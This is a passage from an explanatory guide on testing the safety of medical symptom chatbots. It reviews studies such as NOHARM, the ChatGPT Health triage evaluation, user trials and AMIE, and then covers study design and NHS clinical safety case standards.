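An average score can hide a rare, dangerous reply. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted harmful errors directly. They began with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could recognise the patients. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing an opioid.

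Three doctors rated how appropriate each of the 4,249 actions was, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with an average rating of 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one with an average of 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed on a rating at one end of the scale. Specialists also approved ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding a past illness, which brought the test to 1,100 tasks.

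Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice. Every model did worse when irrelevant details in the cases changed.

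Two Gemini models graded the replies. Across 1,410 decisions, their agreement with doctors (kappa 0.80) was similar to the agreement between doctors (0.78). However, they often scored an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which the models and doctors may not have treated as part of their job. The true share of omissions may therefore be lower, but omissions would still be the main problem unless it were much lower. *IatroBench* (2026), a test with an analysis plan registered in advance, also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it covered.

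The NOHARM cases are hard questions that one doctor sends to another, so the rates don't apply to questions patients type at home. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues tested 222 questions from patients and found 5% to 13% of replies unsafe, depending on the model. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date. The method is more useful to the clinic's company than either set of numbers. The company could ask doctors what a safe reply to each vignette must contain, such as what to do if the pain spreads, and count every item the chatbot leaves out.

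### The ChatGPT Health triage study

In the best-known test of a consumer product, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT Health. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without test findings, and ran the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance. The team collected the 960 responses from 9 to 11 January through the ordinary web interface, starting a new conversation each time.

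Three physician authors independently set the correct answers from published guidelines, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. Half the vignettes had one correct level of urgency and half had two acceptable ones. Each prompt included instructions to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask a question first. The table gives the results for vignettes with one correct answer.

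| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot did best with moderately urgent cases and worst with the least and most urgent ones. In all 33 missed emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Of these, 28 involved asthma and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health correctly named ketoacidosis but still advised waiting for an appointment, although even mild cases need emergency care. The prompts also asked for a confidence level, but this didn't predict whether the chatbot was right once Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed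 for differences between vignettes.

A peer reviewer thought four vignettes were too few to support the main claim. The team responded by adding 128 responses about textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), none of which ChatGPT Health under-triaged. Including these in the main analysis would have made the headline under-triage rate 33 out of 192, or 17%. The reviewer also doubted that the 960 runs counted as 960 separate tests, since the 16 conditions made little difference to most of the advice.

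Reassurance from a relative or friend made the advice in borderline vignettes more likely to shift, but the direction of the effect is much less certain. Of the 40 shifts with or without reassurance, 21 were towards less urgent care, close to the half expected by chance. In vignettes with one correct answer, reassurance had no significant effect on under-triage.

The crisis-line banner was unreliable, appearing in only 41 of 224 responses about suicidal thoughts. In Mount Sinai's announcement, senior author Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner did appear slightly more often when patients with active suicidal thoughts had no method in mind (23 of 96 responses) than when they had one (16 of 96). However, each total comes from a single scenario, so the evidence for an inverted pattern is weak.

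### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues told reviewers that they had tried only one prompt design, but argued that the chatbot was unlikely to do better in practice because real patients give less complete information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the 52% came from the test. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that developers can pay to use.

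The researchers first wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times on each model in each of two formats, one requiring a letter as the answer and the other letting the model answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, the correct answer, when it had to give a letter, but recommended it all 25 times in its own words. GPT-5.2 rose from 4 correct answers to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The effect is large, but it comes from one case.

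Next they tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, without the added reassurance, barriers, or changes of race or gender. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the team replaced eight that did not.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
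| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Prose answers did not improve accuracy on the original vignettes and slightly reduced it on the rewritten ones, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation improves a chatbot's triage. ChatGPT Health was 80.0% accurate on the same 60 versions and missed one of the four emergencies. In that comparison, it performed about as well as the models behind its competitors.

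The 50% figure needs careful interpretation because each miss was advice that two model graders had placed in the 24–48 hour category. In the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the replies typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, but one classified 3 of the 12 replies as emergency advice and the other classified 6.

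A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies rated 20 out of 23 as safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. This opinion matters because asthma produced most of the original failures. But the three doctors who disagreed with this physician had worked from asthma guidelines, and in one version of the case the patient's blood tests suggested respiratory failure. A larger panel of doctors who had no part in either study would be needed to settle the right answer.

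Sixty per cent of the prose replies depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A test that stops after one message can't score what the chatbot would have advised next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers. The software company could write a fact sheet for each vignette and have the tester reveal a fact, such as pain in the left arm, only when the chatbot asks about it. The test would then also penalise a chatbot that doesn't ask.

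### OpenAI's response and later results

OpenAI raised a similar objection to the original study. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes Nadkarni, who said the problem arose in complicated cases where the chatbot had to judge how long a patient could wait.

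The objection is a fair criticism of a prompt that didn't let the chatbot ask questions. But it doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health identified ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two, because it already had the blood results. Some patients will also send only one message and act on the reply.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a physician panel's review of 3,500 responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant highest and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also reported that the share of live health replies with a suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

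Given these results, the January figures are probably out of date. But OpenAI chose the cases, and they weren't the vignettes that ChatGPT Health had failed, so the results don't show whether it would now tell the asthma patient to go to hospital. The Mount Sinai researchers plan to test newer versions and to add children's cases, medication safety and languages other than English.

### How many emergencies a test needs

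Even if everyone agreed on the right answers, four vignettes couldn't establish how often a chatbot misses emergencies. For 33 failures in 64 responses, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63%. But that formula assumes the responses came from 64 unrelated patients, and they came from four vignettes with 16 responses each.

Responses to the same vignette tend to be right or wrong together. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case in 13 of 16 responses when test findings were included and in 15 of 16 when they were not. For ketoacidosis, it did so in 5 of 16 responses with findings and none of 16 without. Treating these four rates (81%, 94%, 31% and 0%) as the data points still gives an average of 52%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%. The study is therefore good evidence that the chatbot mishandled this asthma case in January 2026, but almost no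 evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general.

NOHARM has the same feature on a larger scale, with 11 versions of each case, and Wu and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for it. The correlation between results for versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that all versions always gave the same result. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + 10 × the correlation, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones.

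The same caution applies to a perfect score. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut for the calculation used for Utah's prescription renewals. The 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies came from eight vignettes, so they were not 128 independent cases. Treating them as independent would give a bound of about 2.3%, whereas the exact bound for eight independent cases is 31%.

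To show that its chatbot under-triages fewer than 1% of emergencies, the clinic's software company would need to test it on about 300 different emergencies without a miss. With one miss it would need about 475, and with two about 630. The cases should also resemble the emergencies that the clinic's patients have, since 300 variations on chest pain would be weak evidence of how the chatbot handles sepsis or stroke.

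Checking the 5% miss rate in the hazard log is more realistic. If the chatbot missed 15 of 300 emergencies, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 8%, or between 60 and 160 missed emergencies a month across the 100 practices in the earlier calculation. Running each vignette ten times is still worthwhile because it exposes advice that changes between runs, but the test still has only 300 independent cases.

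### Reporting standards and signs of a weak test

Researchers who test chatbots on health advice can follow the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a reporting guideline meant to make clear how they accessed the model, what they typed and how they judged the replies, so that others can repeat or criticise the work. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (2026), a test of five public chatbots on 22 questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. They chose the questions before they started, kept the first reply to each, and recorded the dates, browser version, location and account settings. They also disclosed that they had not kept some details, including exact times and subscription levels.

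Zhong and colleagues reported their test thoroughly, but the test was easy. Of the 110 replies, 107 got the top mark for agreement with guidelines and none met the criteria for high clinical risk. The researchers concluded that scores so close to the maximum couldn't support any claim about safety. One of their questions asked which sudden leg symptoms need immediate emergency care, which tells the chatbot that there is an emergency. A patient would be more likely to write that her foot has gone cold and numb.

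A clinic that reads a supplier's test report should be wary if any of these apply:

- The report gives a percentage for emergencies but not the number of different emergencies behind it.
- The supplier tested the foundation model and not the finished product. When Wu and colleagues typed cases into clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than in automated tests wherever they could compare the two, though they ran the tests on different dates.
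- The chatbot's developers could have seen the test cases. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave one model their published cases and trained another on them, and both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the ones kept private.
- A model graded its own answers and nobody checked with a different grader. In *IatroBench*, the main grader was Claude Opus, which also had the lowest score for harmful omissions, although the results include a Gemini model's grades for comparison.
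- The supplier has changed the model, its instructions or its reference sources since the test.

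## Testing the chatbot with patients and the public

A vignette test ends when the chatbot replies, but a real patient still has to decide what to do. A woman with a sudden, severe headache may not tell the chatbot how suddenly it started. The chatbot may list migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain as possible causes, and she may settle on migraine because she has heard of it. Or she may read "go to hospital if it gets worse" as permission to wait. The same model could have scored full marks on a vignette that gave it all the facts and asked for one answer.

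*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a finished case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study it cites, doctors used only the referral letter and the history to diagnose 80 new outpatients, and their diagnosis matched the final one in 66 of them. When a chatbot is tested on a complete history, much of the diagnostic work has therefore already been done.

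### The randomised study of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how people assess symptoms and choose care themselves. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults online. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, then said which service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had influenced that choice.

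Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

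| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | More often than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which would put the controls' success rate a little under half. The controls were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had flagged. Participants judged urgency correctly in about 43% of all responses, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate it.

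The finding of "no better than controls" is imprecise because, with 600 responses in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

Scores on the two outcomes were also low for somewhat different reasons. Accuracy in naming conditions fell by about 60 points once people were involved, so the problem was the conversation. Accuracy on urgency fell by only about 12 points, because the models averaged just 56% on their own. Even someone who told the model everything and followed its advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place. The clinic's chatbot recommends a level of care, so its software company has to address both problems.

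### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

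Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One user explained their decision by saying the AI had seemed confident.

The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British user part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and redirected the conversation.

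Changes to the product might fix several of these faults. The clinic's chatbot should ask about warning signs itself, and recommending a single level of care at the end means the patient doesn't have to choose among diagnoses. Advice to users looks less promising. Digital Health Insights describes a Health Chatbot Users' Guide in development, whose provisional "red lines" include using a chatbot in a medical emergency. This rule is sensible, but a patient can't follow it if she doesn't realise that her headache is an emergency.

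### What trials with newer models have shown

The three models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. One of the study's co-authors, a GP, says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but the article doesn't name those studies. The Mount Sinai evaluation of ChatGPT Health, the best-known test of a newer product, involved no patients, so it can't show whether people now use the answers better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave newer models patient-style messages, but these can't show it either, because they were deliberately rewritten to keep every fact, whereas people in the Oxford-led study often left facts out.

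Trials with real users have mostly measured other outcomes. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots in the Google Health App. Two prepared people for an appointment in a structured way, and the third was a control with minimal instructions. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Medical safety was similarly high in all three groups. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether having one is better than having none. Feeling prepared also doesn't mean that someone will go to the right place for care.

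Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomised 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals to standard care without a chatbot or to one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. Forty-two patients finished the four weeks. Patients whose chatbot was personalised with their own clinical data reported fewer unmet information needs about medicines and diet than those with the general version. The differences between the personalised chatbot and standard care were not statistically significant for either topic, but with 14 patients in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

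No direct repeat of the 2024 study with current models seems to have been published. Newer models may well do better, since they ask more questions and miss fewer warning signs, but the size of the gain can't be inferred from a benchmark. Participants in the original study received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, so a small company could afford to run something similar on its own chatbot before release.

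### Simulated patients as a substitute

Many developers use a second language model to play the patient because it costs little and puts nobody at risk. Bean and colleagues checked this method against their real participants. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, better than people on both. They were also far too consistent, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. In scenarios where simulated patients' accuracy on the level of care was 10 percentage points higher, real users' accuracy was only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups'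 accuracy showed no relationship.

Models' exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using them. On 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% when the people using them scored below 20%.

A simulated patient has the whole scenario in front of it, writes clearly and doesn't panic. Better simulators may behave more like people, but their makers need to show this by testing people and simulators on the same cases. Another difficulty arises when the same model powers both the chatbot and the simulated patient, because a model is likely to understand symptoms it has phrased itself. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 powered the triage tool being tested, played the patient and judged the result. People also rated the output for 40 vignettes, which is a useful check on the judge but not on the simulated patient.

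Simulation is still useful for finding faults. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on 30 Japanese symptom vignettes, using 60 invented personas who differed in health literacy, anxiety, finances and access to a doctor. The model kept under-triaging cases with warning signs even when the researchers made its answers more repeatable. If a chatbot fails a cooperative simulated patient, the company should fix the fault, because real patients will usually be harder to help. The company learns much less from a pass. The clinic's software company could run simulations after every model update, but it shouldn't record the pass rate in its hazard log as the rate expected with real patients.

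### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most thoroughly reported clinic study of a patient-facing system tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research chatbot built on Gemini 2.5. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults use AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received the transcript beforehand. Google's parent company funded the work, which appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

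A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the chatbot seriously distressed the patient, if its advice might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The team paused after the first ten patients to review all the data.

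No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but in their March report, Brodeur and colleagues described three occasions when a supervisor added or corrected something. One supervisor checked for a possible emergency that the patient turned out not to have, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected a date. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) put the number of corrected or supplemented chats as high as six in October, with one made-up statement. The two remarks about emergencies directly concern the purpose of the clinic's chatbot, but a study that counted only safety stops would not have recorded them.

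AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended, and its first choice was right for 55. The final diagnosis came from a review of the patients' charts eight weeks after the visit. Doctors who didn't know who had written each management plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Clinicians who had read the transcript completed 44 surveys, rating it helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one.

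With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the shortcut used for vignettes. The study does not estimate how often the chatbot misses emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. Even without that screening, 100 patients would have included only about two emergencies at the clinic's rate of 2%. Every patient in the study also already had an appointment, whereas the clinic's chatbot influences whether a patient gets one.

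The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't speak English as their main language, or had no laptop or desktop computer. Two such patients got through anyway because the reason they gave when booking wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A company that plans to control a risk by excluding such patients should expect some to get through.

Google has since announced a randomized US trial with the healthcare provider Included Health that would compare conversational AI with standard practice (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). This stronger design should provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the trial as ongoing.

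### Designing a study for the clinic's chatbot

The company first has to choose what to compare its chatbot with. Giving the control group no advice would show whether the chatbot has any effect, but this is the easiest comparison for the chatbot to do well in. Having the control group use a search engine is closer to what people normally do. However, the line between search engines and chatbots is blurring, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top, and many people already ask chatbots about health. The researchers should at least record what the control group uses. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a symptom chatbot, included a questionnaire on which search engine and chatbot people consulted.

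If the clinic is thinking of replacing its nurse phone line, the nurse line is the right comparator, even though it is expensive and hard to outperform. An older symptom questionnaire is another option. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed questionnaire with an LLM conversation that ran on the same underlying reasoning engine. The shared engine helps isolate the effect of the conversation. But the researchers analysed past use and didn't randomise anyone, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also work for the company that makes both tools.

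The most useful outcome measure is where patients went for care and whether they needed to be there. A scoping review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice came largely from their stated intentions. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at actual care as well as intentions and found more appropriate use of services. The clinic should count both needless emergency visits and missed emergencies, and report them separately. Patient satisfaction is a poor substitute for either count, because patients may be pleased by false reassurance.

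The number of people a study needs depends heavily on the outcome it measures. Suppose the company runs a scenario study first, and 45% of people using a search engine choose the emergency department when they should. The company needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55% with the chatbot.

Real emergencies are much rarer. If 2% of patients have an emergency, and 8% of those patients fail to seek emergency care on their own compared with 5% using the chatbot, the failures amount to 0.16% and 0.10% of all patients. Detecting that difference takes about 57,000 patients in each group. The original clinic, with 1,000 conversations a month, would need more than nine years. The company's 100 practices would have enough conversations in under two months, though someone would then have to link those conversations to hospital records. Randomising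 whole practices would be simpler but would need even more patients.

The model must stay the same throughout a study. Google switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 encounters because of delays, so its results combine two versions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that was frozen before anyone enrolled. The study also gave one group staff support, which is a good way to find out whether patients can manage the chatbot alone.

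People with low health literacy are easy to leave out of chatbot tests. Bean and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online research platform, and more than half of the AMIE patients were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. Google Research acknowledges that text-only systems can disadvantage people with limited digital or health literacy because they have to describe physical symptoms in writing. The clinic could recruit in its waiting room, let people use their own phones, and have Spanish speakers write the Spanish scenarios themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, designing their chatbot with the community before testing it in a randomised trial.

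After the conversation, a researcher should ask each participant to explain in their own words what they will do next and what would make them go to hospital. This reveals misunderstandings that a multiple-choice question can miss. The company also needs enough participants from each group to estimate that group's success rate. For example, testing about 100 Spanish speakers would give their success rate to within 10 percentage points, but a general sample might include only a dozen, which is too few for a useful estimate.

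An independent ethics committee should approve any study with real patients, who need to know that refusing won't affect their care. It is sensible to start with invented scenarios and then move to a small supervised group, as Google did, because early faults then do the least damage. But live supervision limits what a study can measure. In Boston the physician corrected errors before patients went on to their appointments, so the study can't show what patients would have done with uncorrected advice. To measure this while still protecting patients, the clinic could have each patient record a plan straight after the chat and have a nurse check it a minute later. Anyone who reports a red-flag symptom should go straight to the nurse, even if that means losing some data.

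### Whether a flawed chatbot beats the alternative

GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* which argues that people rely on chatbots more because of failures in access to care than because of a taste for technology. On this view, a chatbot has to improve on what the person would otherwise have done, which at five in the morning might be to worry and wait, but it doesn't have to match a doctor.

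The reasoning is sound, but the best evidence so far doesn't support it for the 2024 models. The control group in the randomised study also had no clinician, but could use free websites. It judged urgency as well as the chatbot group did and was better at naming conditions. Those websites included the NHS's, though, and someone whose country or language has nothing comparable might have gained more from a chatbot.

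Whether the chatbot lowers the overall miss rate depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose some would have decided alone and the rest would have phoned the nurse. With the earlier miss rates of 8% for patients alone, 1% for the nurse line and 5% for the chatbot, the chatbot breaks even when about 57% of users would have decided alone (8 × 0.57 + 1 × 0.43 ≈ 5). Below that share, it raises the miss rate. This could happen if the chatbot is easy to find on the clinic's website and attracts patients who would have called.

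A company could ask people before they use its chatbot what they would do without it, but their answers would be rough guesses. A better test is to invite a random half of a clinic's patients to use the chatbot and follow up everyone in both halves, including those who ignore the invitation. The results then include both people who gain access to advice and people who give up a better source of it. The study should also report results separately for patients who have trouble getting care, since some of them may find it hardest to describe symptoms in writing.

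Even a favourable trial result holds only while the alternatives to the chatbot stay the same. If the clinic cuts the nurse line's hours because the chatbot seems to work well enough, patients who would have phoned lose the better option, and the trial will not have measured that loss.

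## Writing the safety case and having it checked independently

The clinic's software company now has a hazard log, vignette results and perhaps a study with patients, but a practice manager couldn't tell from these alone whether the chatbot was safe enough to put on the practice's website. The safety case combines them into a single argument for the chatbot's safety. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) compares it to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains why the findings justify the conclusion. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and Britain's railways, petrochemical plants and military later adopted them.

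### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a safety claim about specific users in a specific setting. The company then gives evidence for the claim and an argument for why that evidence is enough. It also lists the assumptions it relies on but has not proved, and the conditions of use the clinic must meet for the claim to hold.

In a safety case, the company usually has to show that it has understood each relevant risk and dealt with it well enough. A compliance argument is weaker because it treats a product as safe if the maker followed certain technical standards. Sujan and colleagues concede that developers and regulators usually negotiate what "acceptably safe" means, so they suggest the more modest aim of stating openly which risks remain.

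The main claim for the clinic's chatbot might be that adults who have an emergency and describe their own symptoms to it in English are less likely to go without emergency care than if they had decided alone. The company would also need a similar claim about needless hospital visits. The table breaks the first claim into smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Where the argument could fail |
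|---|---|---|
| The company has found the serious hazards | Hazard log, written with clinicians | Nobody thought of the hazard, as with bromide |
| The chatbot recognises emergencies | 300 different emergency vignettes, run on the finished product | The vignettes include facts that real patients leave out |
| Patients act on the advice | A study that follows where patients went | The volunteers were more confident readers than the clinic's patients |
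| Red-flag rules catch some of the model's mistakes | Tests with misspelled and indirect descriptions | The patient never types the key symptom |
| The clinic keeps the conditions of use | The clinic's own risk assessment and later checks | The clinic cuts the nurse line's hours |
| The results still hold after a model change | A fixed model version and a full retest | The supplier retires the version before the company can retest |

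The second and third claims must both hold. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice in 95% of emergencies, and 8% of emergency patients deciding alone would fail to seek care, as in the earlier calculations. If every under-triaged patient stays at home, about 97% of the correctly advised patients must go to hospital for the chatbot to match patients deciding alone (0.92 ÷ 0.95). The target is a little lower if some under-triaged patients go anyway, but it is still high, and the US COVID-19 tool described earlier fell well short of it. The vignette result is also uncertain. If the true miss rate were 8%, the upper limit calculated earlier, the chatbot would be no better than patients deciding alone, even if everyone followed its advice.

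Good evidence about software can fail to support a claim about care, as an ambulance study shows. Human operators miss around 25% of cardiac arrests reported by phone, and the Danish company Corti built an AI system that listens to the calls and alerts them. Sujan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Corti, describe a Danish trial in which the system recognised cardiac arrests better than operators did, but operators who had its help did not improve significantly. Too many false alarms may have reduced their confidence in it, or they may already have been too good to improve much. A safety case that cited only the software's accuracy would have left out this result. The planned safety case for the Welsh ambulance service also had to show that the system could handle calls in Welsh, although there were few Welsh cardiac arrest calls to train it on. The clinic's company has the same problem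 with Spanish, and the simplest honest solution is to leave Spanish speakers out of the claim until it has tested its system with them.

### The English standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has the most developed working system for clinical safety cases in health software. It divides the work between two standards named after the Data Coordination Board, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the product. The NHS introduced them in 2009, and the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

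Under DCB0129, the manufacturer writes a clinical risk management plan, keeps a hazard log and summarises its argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's set of requirements for suppliers, includes all three and states that the log should follow each hazard from detection to monitoring. The deploying organisation then assesses how the product will work with its own staff and patients. The clinic's company could therefore reuse one report for all its customers, but each English practice would need its own local assessment. A practice that copied another's could easily miss local hazards, such as its phone lines closing at lunchtime.

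The maker and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who reviews the risks, makes sure they are managed before launch, and signs off the product. The officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker. The maker chooses and pays its own officer, so that officer's sign-off is a professional judgement but not an independent one. The deploying organisation's officer provides a second opinion, if they have the time and expertise to disagree.

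The deploying organisation also has a right to the maker's safety case report. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, contrasts this with ISO 14971, under which a device maker must disclose the remaining risks to customers but needn't share its risk file. The safety case report must identify any "transferred" controls, which are safeguards the maker expects the customer to provide. For the clinic's chatbot, these would include a staffed nurse line. An English practice should find out about them before it signs the contract.

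The standards may not cover this chatbot. Shahidipour, who works for NHS England, says they apply to a software medical device that is part of a health IT system but not to a standalone one, even when the NHS deploys it. On that reading, a symptom chatbot that writes to patients' records would be covered, while one that only displays advice on a website might not be. That would be odd, because the standalone version gives the same advice and leaves no note for a clinician to see. The definition in the standards is broader and covers any product that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes. A practice should ask for the safety case whether or not the standards apply.

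### How many products have a safety case

The standards have been weakly enforced. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and regional boards, and 178 of them reported 14,747 deployments of digital health products. Among deployments with assurance data, only 17.3% had safety case reports under both standards, and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations said that all their products were fully assured, and 16 said that none were.

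These figures cover documentation, so they don't show that 70% of the products are dangerous. The organisations also seem to have counted products differently, since three trusts reported only three each. But even allowing for a large counting error, thousands of deployments have no recorded safety case, and nobody checks compliance centrally. The survey didn't cover GP practices, which usually have fewer specialists to do this work than hospital trusts do.

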